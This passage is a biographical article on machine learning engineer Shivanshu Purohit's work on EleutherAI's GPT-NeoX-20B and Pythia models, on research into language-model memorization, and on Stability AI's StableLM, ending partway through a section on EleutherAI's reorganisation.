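# Shivanshu Purohit: engineering work, posts and public views at EleutherAI

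## From volunteer to GPT-NeoX-20B, 2020 to 2022

Shivanshu Purohit is a machine learning engineer who works on freely downloadable language models. Purohit joined the research group EleutherAI as a volunteer in 2020, co-authored the papers on its GPT-NeoX-20B and Pythia models, and took a job at Stability AI in 2022. By 2023 Purohit was EleutherAI's head of engineering.

EleutherAI began as a Discord server in July 2020. Its founders wanted an open counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just announced and that outsiders could use only with OpenAI's permission and through its servers. A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each prediction from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Engineers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints,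 so they can restart after a crash or study how the model developed. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not its makers also release the code and data.

*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes most of the early participants as software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server and work on a project for as long as they liked. The group had no formal membership, so no staff list exists for these years. The evidence for who did what comes from author lists, contribution statements and the history of the code.

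In a contribution to EleutherAI's retrospective on its first year (EleutherAI, 2021), Purohit recalls hearing of the group in August 2020, during a paper discussion on Yannic Kilcher's Discord server. Purohit had no access to GPT-3 and wondered how EleutherAI, a "rag-tag discord server", could hope to replicate it. Purohit only watched at first, and does not say when the first contribution came. Purohit signed the piece in July 2021 as "ML Engineer" and thanked friends from EleutherAI for help in finding a first stable job.

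### GPT-Neo, the Pile and the move to GPUs

The group's first computing power came from Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gave researchers free time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Connor Leahy, a co-founder, already had an allocation. To use it, the volunteers had to write their training code, GPT-Neo, in TensorFlow and a more obscure library built on top of it, and the retrospective consists largely of joking complaints about both. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI assembled the Pile, 825 GiB of English text from 22 sources that include scientific papers, books, web pages and program code, and published a paper on it on New Year's Day 2021. On 21 March, the group released two GPT-Neo models, of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, which had been on the volunteers' hard drives for several months.

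Purohit told this story using "we" in a 2023 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 087*. But Purohit is not among the five authors Phang and colleagues cite for GPT-Neo (Sid Black, Leo Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy and Stella Biderman) or the twelve they cite for the Pile, and is not listed as an author of the evaluation harness, EleutherAI's software for testing models. Volunteers can help without being named as authors, so the lists do not prove that Purohit had no part in this work. They do mean that "we" in the interview refers to EleutherAI as a group, at least until GPT-NeoX.

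GPT-NeoX is the group's software for training large models on many GPUs, the graphics chips that most of the field uses for training. It exists because of CoreWeave, a cloud company. The day after the Pile paper appeared, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave would supply the GPUs for a model on the scale of GPT-3. Neither side paid the other. In return for the GPUs, the volunteers promised to thank CoreWeave prominently, produce a compressed version of the model that would be easier to run, and make the weights public. Purohit said in the interview that CoreWeave offered to build a cluster to the group's recommendations and let the group train on it before paying customers arrived.

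An early description of the software, EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX*, gives a 175-billion-parameter replication of GPT-3 as the goal. A global GPU shortage then delayed the hardware for most of 2021. In the meantime, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki used the spare TPUs to train GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. The later 20-billion-parameter model follows its design almost exactly.

Purohit is one of sixteen authors listed on the first citable version of the software. Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-neox*, a third-party index of the code repository, attributes 27 of its 1,885 commits (recorded changes to the code) to Purohit, compared with 395 to Biderman and 222 to Josh Levy-Kramer. Commits are a crude measure because one may fix a typo while another adds a subsystem, and the count includes work done well after 2022. Still, it suggests Purohit was more likely a contributor than a principal developer.

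### Fitting 20 billion parameters onto 96 GPUs

CoreWeave's cluster was ready in the second half of 2021. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes twelve servers with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs each, 96 in all, and a model of 44 layers. The main obstacle was GPU memory, which was limited to 40 GB per GPU.

Training takes far more memory than the parameters themselves. With 16-bit arithmetic and an optimizer of the Adam type (the procedure that turns the model's errors into adjustments), engineers usually reckon on about 16 bytes per parameter. Two hold the parameter. Two hold its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment that the current batch of text calls for. The other twelve hold the optimizer's state: a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. For this model that makes

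20 billion × 16 bytes = 320 GB,

or eight times what one GPU can hold.

The team split the model across GPUs in two ways. Tensor parallelism divides the large matrices in every layer between two GPUs, which each multiply their half and then combine the results. Pipeline parallelism divides the layers into four consecutive stages of 11, and each stage passes its output to the next. Each stage used two GPUs, so one copy of the model filled the eight GPUs of one server, with 2.5 billion parameters on each.

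At 16 bytes apiece, though, 2.5 billion parameters need 40 GB. The GPU would be full before it had processed a word, with no room for the intermediate results of the calculation. The remaining saving came from ZeRO, a method for removing duplicates. With a copy of the model in each of the twelve servers, ordinary training would store the same optimizer state twelve times over. In the setting that the team used, called stage 1, each copy keeps a twelfth of that state, so the twelve bytes per parameter shrink to one:

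2.5 billion × (2 + 2 + 1) bytes = 12.5 GB.

That leaves about 27 GB free on each GPU. This estimate is based on the published settings, and Black and colleagues do not give a memory breakdown.

The twelve copies also shared out the reading, an arrangement called data parallelism. In each training step a copy took four passages of 2,048 tokens at a time, ran them through the four stages, and repeated this 32 times while adding up the gradients. Then the copies pooled their gradients and made one common update. Twelve copies times four passages times 32 rounds gives 1,536 passages, or about 3.15 million tokens per step. (The paper's text has 1,538, a number that does not divide by twelve.)

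Tensor and pipeline parallelism need constant traffic between GPUs. The layout kept this traffic inside each server, where connections are fastest, and only data exchanged between copies of the model crossed the network. Black and colleagues report that each GPU sustained 117 teraFLOPS, or 117 trillion arithmetic operations per second.

### The run and its mistakes

Getting that far took longer than planned. According to a second EleutherAI retrospective, covering the period after July 2021, the volunteers were new to InfiniBand, the network between the servers, and needed two weeks of trial and error to make it perform acceptably. They then started the run in such a hurry that they forgot to plan storage for the checkpoints.

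Unlike most teams, which delete old checkpoints, EleutherAI wanted to keep them all for research, but the disk it had assigned was too small. At two bytes each, the parameters alone take about 40 GB per save, and the configuration file sets a save every 500 steps. Over 150,000 steps, that comes to 300 saves and 12 terabytes, before any optimizer state. The volunteers decided to leave the run alone and move files to slower storage by hand. More than once they forgot, and the run crashed when the disk filled up.

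Another mistake sat in the model itself. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind all these models, contains an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. GPT-NeoX-20B computes the two side by side instead of one after the other, because the GPUs then need to synchronize once and not twice; in the code behind GPT-J this had raised speed by 15 percent. Both parts were meant to receive the same normalized input, that is, the input x rescaled to a standard range by a step called layer norm (LN):

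x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x)).

Through an oversight the code gave the feed-forward part a layer norm of its own:

x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x)).

By the time anyone noticed the mistake, the run was too far along to restart. Black and colleagues disclosed the mistake even though later small-scale experiments showed no difference in performance.

Searching for good training settings at full size was also too expensive, so they interpolated the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, from the values OpenAI had published for its models of 13 and 175 billion parameters. The paper's text gives the result as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵. The configuration file has 9.7 × 10⁻⁵, ten times more, and the file must be right, because its final rate of 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ is 10 percent of the starting value, as the text specifies. The model card, EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B*, repeats the wrong figure.

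EleutherAI had hoped to release the model at the end of 2021. The model was still improving when it reached the end of the Pile, after about 300 billion tokens. Common practice then was to stop after one pass, but the team began a second. The error on held-out text kept falling, and training ended in late January 2022 after 1,830 hours.

The amount of text the model had been trained on by then is uncertain. EleutherAI's retrospective gives 400 billion tokens, while Black and colleagues report 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 472 billion. Neither source explains the gap. The larger figure is better supported, because the model card also gives 150,000 steps and the configuration file ends the learning-rate schedule there, whereas the retrospective is an informal post from about a year later.

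### Purohit's part, and the results

The paper has seventeen authors, listed alphabetically after the three lead authors, so Purohit's thirteenth place does not indicate level of contribution. Appendix A, which sets out individual contributions, lists Purohit once, under "Scientific Experimentation", in the entry "Evaluations", with Biderman, Gao, Jonathan Tow, Black, Horace He and Laurence Golding. Purohit is not in the entries for training infrastructure or for scaling and optimization. Both list Black, Biderman, Quentin Anthony and Samuel Weinbach, and the infrastructure entry also lists Eric Hallahan. The February 2022 draft of *GPT-NeoX-20B* already contained the same attribution. On this evidence, Purohit helped test the model, and other people designed the parallel layout. No document records how the seven evaluators divided the testing.

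The testers ran the model on standard benchmarks, mostly "zero-shot" (without worked examples in the prompt). They compared it with a 13-billion-parameter open-weight model from the FairSeq project and with OpenAI's commercial GPT-3 models, whose sizes they had to estimate. The scores below, from Black and colleagues, are percentages of correct answers.

| Zero-shot test | GPT-NeoX-20B | FairSeq 13B | GPT-3 Curie (about 6.7B) | GPT-3 DaVinci (about 175B) |
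|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 72.0 | 70.9 | 69.3 | 75.2 |
| ARC Challenge (science questions) | 38.0 | 34.5 | 33.4 | 43.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.9 | 27.0 | 19.6 | 40.9 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 53.5 | 55.4 | 50.5 | 59.2 |

Across 32 evaluations, GPT-NeoX-20B beat FairSeq 13B on 22, lost on four and tied within the margin of error on six. Its worst loss was on HellaSwag, and the team had no explanation for it. DaVinci outperformed it on nearly everything. One exception was two-digit subtraction, where GPT-NeoX-20B got 68.0 percent correct and DaVinci got 58.0, but DaVinci led on two-digit addition, 76.9 percent to 57.0. Black and colleagues warned against reading much into the arithmetic results, because other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on sums that occur often in the Pile. GPT-NeoX-20B solved fewer than 2 percent of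 the problems in every category of MATH, a set of competition problems.

The paper puts more emphasis on a "few-shot" result. With five worked examples in the prompt, GPT-NeoX-20B gained an average of 6.0 percentage points, while FairSeq 13B gained only 1.8. But on the fifteen language tests for which the paper prints the model's scores with and without examples, the gain was about 0.2 points, so most of the improvement must have come from the arithmetic and knowledge questions.

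EleutherAI's announcement showed GPT-NeoX-20B scoring below FairSeq 13B on standard language tests because of a bug in the code that merged the model's separately stored pieces into one file. The paper's numbers come from the unmerged version, but people kept asking about the disappointing scores long afterwards. The volunteers also found that on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options, scoring the model on the full text of the right answer instead of its letter raised results by as much as going from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters. The model card now lists an MMLU score of 25.0 percent from a later public leaderboard, the same as random guessing would yield.

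EleutherAI released the weights on 9 February 2022 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, arguing that safety researchers outside the large companies needed such access. The finished model takes up about 41 GB at two bytes per parameter and could run on a single A6000, a workstation GPU. EleutherAI also promised the intermediate checkpoints in the paper. It offered them to anyone who asked, but about a year later had received no serious request.

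GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it was released. By the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth in size with two others, and the largest open-weight model was as big as GPT-3. By then several of EleutherAI's leaders had left for other employers, and Purohit, who was working at Stability AI, was training a new set of models to study how language models learn.

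## Pythia and the research on memorization, 2022 to 2023

Those models became Pythia, which EleutherAI built more for experiments than for everyday use. Researchers already knew that larger language models predict text better, and that the improvement follows a regular pattern. They knew much less about when in training a model learns a fact, a bias or a passage it can recite, and whether a larger model does so earlier or just more often. To find out, they needed models that differed as little as possible except in size, with frequent checkpoints and a record of the text each checkpoint had been trained on.

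No public models met these conditions in 2022. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared six existing families. Meta's OPT came in nine sizes, but Meta had not released its training data, and some sizes had only two public checkpoints. BLOOM, from the BigScience research workshop, had as few as eight checkpoints for some sizes. Its engineers had also restarted failing runs from an earlier point and skipped the text that caused the problem, so the sizes were not all trained on quite the same data. Researchers often treated EleutherAI's models, from GPT-Neo to GPT-NeoX-20B, as one family, although the models differ in design, tokenizer and data order.

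### One order of text for every size

The *Pythia* paper covers eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice with the GPT-NeoX software, once on the Pile and once on a copy without its near-duplicate documents, which makes sixteen models. Every training step takes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens:

1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 tokens.

Each Pythia model was trained for 143,000 steps, or just under 300 billion tokens. The Pile contains 334 billion tokens with Pythia's tokenizer, more than the 300 billion often quoted, so the standard models were not trained on about a tenth of it. The deduplicated copy has 207 billion, and the models trained on that copy went through it about one and a half times.

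The Pythia team saved a checkpoint of each model before training began, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000, for a total of 154 per model. EleutherAI also released a script that rebuilds the exact batch of training data used at any step.

At checkpoint 1,000, the smallest and largest standard Pythia models have each processed the same 1,000 × 2,097,152 tokens in the same order, about 2.1 billion tokens or 0.7 percent of their training. If the 12B model can reproduce a passage from step 600 and the 70M model cannot, the difference does not come from the training text. Size is the obvious explanation, but not quite the only one. Small models usually train at higher learning rates, and the team set 10 × 10⁻⁴ for the 70M model and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for the 12B. Depth also does not rise steadily with size, since the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1.0B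 model has only 16.

The team chose consistency over performance where the two conflicted. It computed attention and feed-forward layers in parallel at every model size, although earlier work had found that this hurts models below 6 billion parameters. It also used batches four to eight times larger than was usual for models under a billion parameters. Neither choice visibly hurt the models, and Pythia performed about as well as OPT models of the same size.

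Training one 12B Pythia model took 72,300 GPU hours, and training one model of every size took 136,070 in total. The team trained two sets of models twice each, so Biderman and colleagues put the total at 544,280 GPU hours, roughly three times what GPT-NeoX-20B took. This is probably an underestimate, because it multiplies the hours for one set by four, and the first round ran without Flash Attention, a faster way of computing the attention part of each layer. Stability AI supplied the computing power.

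### New names, new models and Purohit's part

EleutherAI released the first models on 16 December 2022 and described them as ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper gives the range as 70 million to 12 billion for the same eight sizes, which EleutherAI renamed on 20 January 2023. 19M became 70M, 125M became 160M, 350M became 410M, 800M became 1.0B, 1.3B became 1.4B, 2.7B became 2.8B, 6.7B became 6.9B and 13B became 12B.

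The new names include the parameters in two large tables, one that turns each input token into a list of numbers and one that turns numbers back into token predictions. These tables hold nearly three quarters of the smallest model's parameters. Without them it has 18.9 million, which is why it was called "19M". The number in the largest model's name went down instead of up because the old name, "13B", was never accurate. That model has 11.3 billion parameters without the tables.

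The models also changed. In the first release, the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models had trained with batches of 4 million tokens, so after the same number of steps they had processed twice as much text as the others. The learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but stopped at a tenth of its starting value for the others. The team fixed both inconsistencies, added the early checkpoints, retrained all the models and replaced the public versions on 31 March 2023. It then reran all the experiments, so the paper's results come from the second version. Results from before that date may concern the first version.

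In its retrospective, written before the replacement, EleutherAI called Pythia a "pet project" of Stella Biderman's that had come to fruition thanks to the hard work of Hailey Schoelkopf and Purohit. The paper has thirteen authors, and its contribution statement describes Purohit's role more specifically and more modestly: "Optimized the model implementation, advised the choice of hyperparameters." Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and batch size. Quentin Anthony has the same two credits and also helped write the paper. Schoelkopf trained the models, and Biderman conceived and led the project.

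Optimizing the implementation means making the training code run faster or use less memory, which matters on a project of half a million GPU hours. The record does not show which improvements were Purohit's. Vincent Hellendoorn contributed Flash Attention, the improvement the paper singles out, and the team thanks him separately. Purohit may have had a larger share in the first release than in the second, which would explain EleutherAI's warmer wording, but no document confirms this.

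### Pronouns, rare numbers and repeated runs

In the first of the paper's three case studies, the team started from checkpoints of four deduplicated models (70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B) and repeated the last 7 percent of training, about 21 billion tokens, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. For the 1.4B model, it also did the same with the last 21 percent. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in behaviour had to come from the pronouns. On WinoBias, a test of whether a model links occupations to stereotypical pronouns, stereotyped answers became less frequent at every size, and the 6.9B model moved from a stereotypical bias to the opposite one. General language performance dropped only slightly.

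In another study, the team tested whether models do better on things that appear often in their training data. They compared multiplication accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the numbers with accuracy on the least frequent tenth. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 12B model's gap grew from 13.2 percentage points at step 13,000 to 47.0 at step 65,000 and 75.6 at the end. The 160M model's final gap was only 8.6 points, because it could hardly multiply. Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000 in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more. The multiplication figures look more gradual, since the 2.8B model already had a gap of 33.6 points at step 39,000.

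All these results come from one training run per model. A different random seed, the number that determines a model's starting parameters and the shuffling of its data, might have produced different ones. The team had considered repeating the runs, but estimated that 25 seeds would cost about 10 million dollars. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, later did this for small models. They trained nine more seeds at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M, 45 runs in all, and released about 7,000 new checkpoints. (EleutherAI had added the 14M and 31M sizes after the original paper.)

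Training was largely stable. Accuracy was similar across seeds, and only two runs stood out, both at 410 million parameters, with sudden spikes in the training error. Individual answers were less stable, and models of the same size ended up agreeing at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gender-bias scores also varied a lot between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias. This variation calls for caution about the pronoun study, at least for its smaller models. The frequency effect appeared mainly at 2.8 billion parameters and above, where nobody has published repeated Pythia runs.

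### Does the order of training text affect memorization?

In the remaining case study, several of the authors expected models to memorize text seen later in training more, because a model would have had less time to absorb it into its general picture of language. If so, developers could make models less likely to memorize sensitive passages by moving them to the start of training.

To test this, the team gave a finished model the first 32 tokens of every training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. It then counted the memorized sequences in consecutive groups of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes random events that occur at a constant rate. If groups contain λ memorized sequences on average, the probability of finding k in a group is

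P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

The 12B model memorized 1.62 percent of its sequences, so a group of 512 should contain about 8.3 memorized sequences on average, and most groups should contain between 5 and 11. The real counts fitted this Poisson distribution very well. Biderman and colleagues concluded that training order has little effect on memorization.

This was too strong. The test detects clusters well but is bad at detecting a slow trend, because it pools all the groups regardless of when they came. If the average had risen steadily from 7.8 to 8.8 during training, an increase of 13 percent, the variance of the pooled counts would have gone from 8.3 to about 8.4, a change too small to see on a plot.

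Two later groups used finer measures on the same models and found an effect. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, looked at the probability a model assigns to a passage, which can rise long before the model can recite it. They measured how much this (on a logarithmic scale) changed between the checkpoint just before the model trained on the passage and a later one, and subtracted the change for text it never trained on:

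memorization = (later − before, trained text) − (later − before, held-out text).

The subtraction removes the model's general improvement, provided that the model would otherwise have improved at the same pace on both kinds of text. By this measure, memorization depended on a passage's position in the training order and on the learning rate, and it was stronger and lasted longer in larger models.

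In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the effect to trace a model's origin. They ranked training passages by position in the training order and by the probability the model gives them, and found that the two rankings were correlated for the deduplicated 6.9B model. The standard 6.9B model, which had processed its data in a different order, showed almost no correlation with the deduplicated model's order, as it should. The signal is very noisy for a single passage, but over many passages it remains detectable even after someone else trains the model further. The group tested more than 40 modified versions of Pythia and OLMo, another openly documented model family. In all but six cases, a correlation as strong as the one they found would arise by chance at most about once in a hundred million times.

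Biderman has accepted the correction. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe the 2023 finding as an initial null result and say that better methods confirmed the original hypothesis. They also cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, so the pattern may not be a simple rise. A cleaner approach is to plant passages at chosen times. *Hubble* (2025) introduced six 1B models for this, each with the planted text confined to one half or one quarter of training.

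The Pythia team had told developers that changing when a model sees sensitive text in training would not make it less likely to memorize that text. They still recommended putting the text first so that developers could check for memorization early. The newer findings strengthen the case for doing so, because the model then also has longer to forget the text. It is less clear how much this reduces word-for-word recitation, since a statistically obvious shift in probabilities can change few of the passages a model recites.

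### Predicting what a large model will memorize

Developers want to know before an expensive training run whether the model will memorize particular passages, such as someone's medical details. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues used Pythia to try to predict this. According to the contribution statement, Purohit, one of the seven authors, optimized the implementation and helped run the memorization tests, which USVSN Sai Prashanth had implemented.

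Speed mattered here too. Running text through a model costs about a third as much as training on it, so testing seven checkpoints on all of the text would have cost more than the training itself. The team therefore tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, 32 as the prompt and 32 as the continuation. The model always picks its most probable next token, and the score is the share of positions where its output matches the original:

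score = (number of matching tokens) / 32.

A sequence counts as memorized only if its score is 1, so one with 31 of 32 tokens correct, which scores 0.97, does not count. Because tokens are compared position by position, one extra word near the start can also misalign everything after it. Even under this strict rule, the 12B model memorized 1.62 percent of about 146 million sequences, or some 2.4 million.

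The team used the sequences a cheaper model had memorized to predict what the finished 12B model would memorize. Precision is the share of predicted sequences that the 12B model did memorize. Recall is the share of the 12B model's memorized sequences that had been predicted. Recall matters more to a developer worried about memorization, because a missed sequence leaves them with an expensive finished model that may leak private data, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap test run.

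The table gives selected results from Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues. The compute shares follow from their rule of thumb that training takes 6 × parameters × tokens operations.

| Predictor | Share of the 12B model's training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M, fully trained | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
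| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12B after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

If a small model memorizes a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but the reverse does not hold. The 1.4B model missed about a million of the sequences that the 12B model memorized, or 45 percent of them. The word "emergent" in the title refers to passages like these, which a large model memorizes with no sign of it in smaller ones.

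Early checkpoints of the large model did no better than smaller finished models trained with the same compute. At 58 percent of the compute for the 12B model's full training run, the finished 6.9B model had a recall of 0.795 and the unfinished 12B only 0.711. The comparison is rough, because the team restricted at least part of its checkpoint analysis to the first 23 million sequences. An earlier draft had reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The team corrected the figures and conclusions, and thanked three readers for finding errors. Biderman, Khan and colleagues still wrote in 2026 that checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller finished models. The corrected recall figures support this only for late checkpoints, which require most of the compute of a full training run.

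The team's advice for planning a training run depends on how much compute is available for testing. Below about 1 percent of the final run's compute, a larger model stopped early predicts memorization better than a smaller one trained for longer. Between 1 and 10 percent, size makes little difference. Above 10 percent, the best choice is the smallest model that can use the full test budget without training on more text than the final model will. For any test budget above 1 percent, the team recommends putting the sensitive passages first so that the test model is sure to process them. None of these tests can show that a passage is safe, so a developer who must not leak it should remove it from the data.

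Later work has improved prediction but not solved it. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied how each training update raises or lowers a model's error on a given passage. At step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through training, they could predict with 90.6 percent accuracy which passages the finished 1B model would memorize, against 84.4 percent using only the model's error on the passage. But half of the 128 passages they tested were memorized, and memorized passages are rare in real data. If 1.6 percent of passages are memorized and the method misclassifies a tenth of both memorized and unmemorized passages, only about one flagged passage in eight would be a true case. Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the calculations also take too much compute to run on a whole dataset. In June 2026, Biderman,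 Khan and colleagues listed the prediction of specific memorized sequences as an open problem.

Other researchers have also found problems with the definition. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the sequences they sampled from the 2023 team's published list of memorized text. They suspect the cause is tiny numerical differences between computers, which can change one token and so make a memorized sequence count as non-memorized. Small changes to the prompt have an even larger effect. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the prompts for about 10,000 sequences from the same release. On a looser score from 0 to 1, memorized passages lost about 0.6. Other passages lost 0.01, but their scores were already low. A model that fails the 32-token test may therefore still have memorized most of the passage,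 or may need a slightly different prompt to reproduce it.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, make the opposite objection, that such tests count too much. A model can count from 1 to 1,000 without having memorized that text. They would call a passage memorized only if training on it makes the model better at predicting it than the model could ever become by learning from everything else. They worked mainly with artificial languages, where it is easier to estimate how predictable a passage is. They argue that many reported cases of memorization would not count under their definition. This is a good objection to using the 1.62 percent as a measure of rote learning. It matters less for privacy, because printing someone's details does harm however the model arrived at them.

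## Posts at Stability AI and the EleutherAI Institute, 2022 to 2026

This kind of work was already Purohit's job when the Pythia papers came out in 2023. Purohit had become a full-time research engineer in 2022 at Stability AI, a London startup best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The month is not known, but Purohit said in a late March 2023 interview on The Jim Rutt Show that it was around the time the company began to support EleutherAI. Most of what is known about the job comes from that interview.

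### Keeping the runs alive

Purohit trained large models, and much of the job was watching them train. Purohit described spending about ten hours a day in front of one or more screens, hoping nothing would crash. So many runs were going at once that restarting them all could take half an hour.

Runs on more GPUs crash more often, because the GPUs exchange results at every step and one broken GPU usually stops all the others. As an illustration, if each GPU failed once in five years on average, a run on 256 GPUs would lose one about every seven days, and a run on 2,560 would lose one about every 17 hours.

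Every couple of weeks Purohit also found a software bug that had never appeared with smaller models or fewer GPUs. Code that trains a 10-billion-parameter model on 256 GPUs may behave quite differently with a model ten times larger, and differently again on ten times as many GPUs. Searching the web didn't help, because the few people who had run into such problems had discussed them in private chats.

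According to Purohit, Stability AI started with 30 or 40 A100 GPUs, hosted by Amazon, and had 6,000 or 7,000 by March 2023. Purohit estimated that this would rank seventh or eighth among the world's publicly listed supercomputers. These are an employee's round numbers, and a Stability AI model card confirms only that the company had a cluster at Amazon and used 256 A100s for one run. If Purohit's numbers are right, the 544,280 GPU hours that the Pythia team reported would have taken the original 40 GPUs a year and a half, and the later 6,000 less than four days. Purohit also said that research groups like EleutherAI were using nearly all of this capacity, which is probably an exaggeration, since Stability AI was developing its own image models at the same time.

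Purohit explained the startup's funding of EleutherAI's research by saying that EleutherAI could not keep training ever larger models without a rich benefactor, and that Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, had offered to pay for many open-source projects. This explains why EleutherAI accepted the money better than why Stability AI offered it.

Stability AI's statements suggest a commercial reason. In April 2023, the company argued that businesses would want models they could adapt without handing over sensitive data or depending on one or two suppliers. EleutherAI's work gave it a head start on building such models. Stability AI based its first language models on the GPT-NeoX design, built their dataset on the Pile, and trained a later version with a modified copy of the GPT-NeoX software.

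Stability AI also gained some prestige. In the same statement, it counted GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia as part of its experience in releasing models with EleutherAI, although only Pythia had used its computing power.

### The planned suite and StableLM

In the interview, Purohit also described the next project, a joint effort by Stability AI and EleutherAI. Stability AI would provide the computing power and some of the staff. Others on the project were working part-time at the company and about to move to EleutherAI. They planned a dataset of roughly 2 trillion tokens and a suite of models from 1 billion to 60 or 70 billion parameters. Purohit stressed that the token count was approximate, because different tokenizers give different counts for the same text.

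The upper limit came from the hardware. The largest GPU memory then available was 80 GB, and engineers can store a finished model's parameters at reduced precision, with one byte for each:

70 billion × 1 byte = 70 GB.

A model of that size would just fit on one GPU, with about 10 GB left for the calculation itself.

The long training followed from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022. DeepMind had trained a 70-billion-parameter model on far more text than usual, and it outperformed GPT-3, a model two and a half times as large. Purohit wanted to apply the lesson to small models, and suspected that models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens, would come close to ChatGPT. That is much more text than DeepMind's rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter suggests for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, which does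 not include the cost of running the model afterwards. Someone who expects many users can save money overall by training a small model for longer.

Stability AI had enough hardware for the largest model, if Purohit's figures are right. By the rule of thumb that the Pythia team used, training it would take

6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

This comes to about 2 million GPU hours at the speed GPT-NeoX-20B's GPUs reached, or two weeks on 6,000 GPUs. The company would have had to stop everything else for those two weeks. The estimate doesn't include time lost to crashes.

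Stability AI released StableLM on 19 April 2023, less than four weeks after the interview. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI releases open-source language model* (2023) described it as the first of a planned series. The table compares Purohit's description with the release, using the company's announcement and its code repository, *StableLM* (2023).

| | Purohit's plan, March 2023 | StableLM, April 2023 |
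|---|---|---|
| Model sizes | 1 billion to 60 or 70 billion parameters | 3 and 7 billion released; 15, 30 and 65 billion in progress; 175 billion planned |
| Dataset | About 2 trillion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens, of which each released model had trained on 800 billion |
| What outsiders would get | Models, code, data and training settings | Models; details of the data and training to follow |
| Published by | EleutherAI and Stability AI together | Stability AI |

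StableLM was very probably the first result of the project Purohit had described, since the sizes and the amount of text are so similar. Purohit had mentioned running the training of the new suite and not yet having a name for it. But Stability AI released StableLM under its own name and mentioned EleutherAI only as a partner on earlier models.

The StableLM release did not credit Purohit either. The announcement names no individuals. The only person thanked in the repository is Dakota Mahan, for help with the chat versions, and Stability AI's model card, *StableLM-Tuned-Alpha*, lists the developer as Stability AI. Purohit very likely worked on StableLM, but this is an inference from the interview.

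Purohit had also hoped that the project would release the first publicly available model trained with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly, on a base model of its own. RLHF needs expensive data, and he estimated that 100,000 examples written to order would cost 1 to 5 million dollars. Instead of using RLHF, the company fine-tuned the chat versions of StableLM on five existing collections of conversations and instructions, and announced a crowd-sourced RLHF programme for later.

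Jim Rutt, the host, offered $50,000 towards making the project's RLHF data public. Purohit replied that someone else would have to decide and promised to raise it with the colleague who oversaw most of that work. Purohit evidently ran the training but did not have the final say over what the company released.

In August 2023 Stability AI published second versions of the 3B and 7B models. The file history of Stability AI's *stablelm-base-alpha-7b-v2* (2023) shows that Jonathan Tow, who had helped test GPT-NeoX-20B, uploaded the 7B model. There is no sign that the company released the 15-, 30- or 65-billion-parameter models from the April list.

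### From Discord server to institute

While Stability AI was growing, EleutherAI had nearly collapsed. After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, it went through an "identity crisis" from April to July 2022, in the words of its second retrospective. Connor Leahy and Sid Black had founded Conjecture, a company that researched AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). Leo Gao and Ben Wang went to OpenAI, and Stability AI hired most of the people who worked on image generation. The remaining volunteers went wherever research was happening, so even less research happened on EleutherAI's server.

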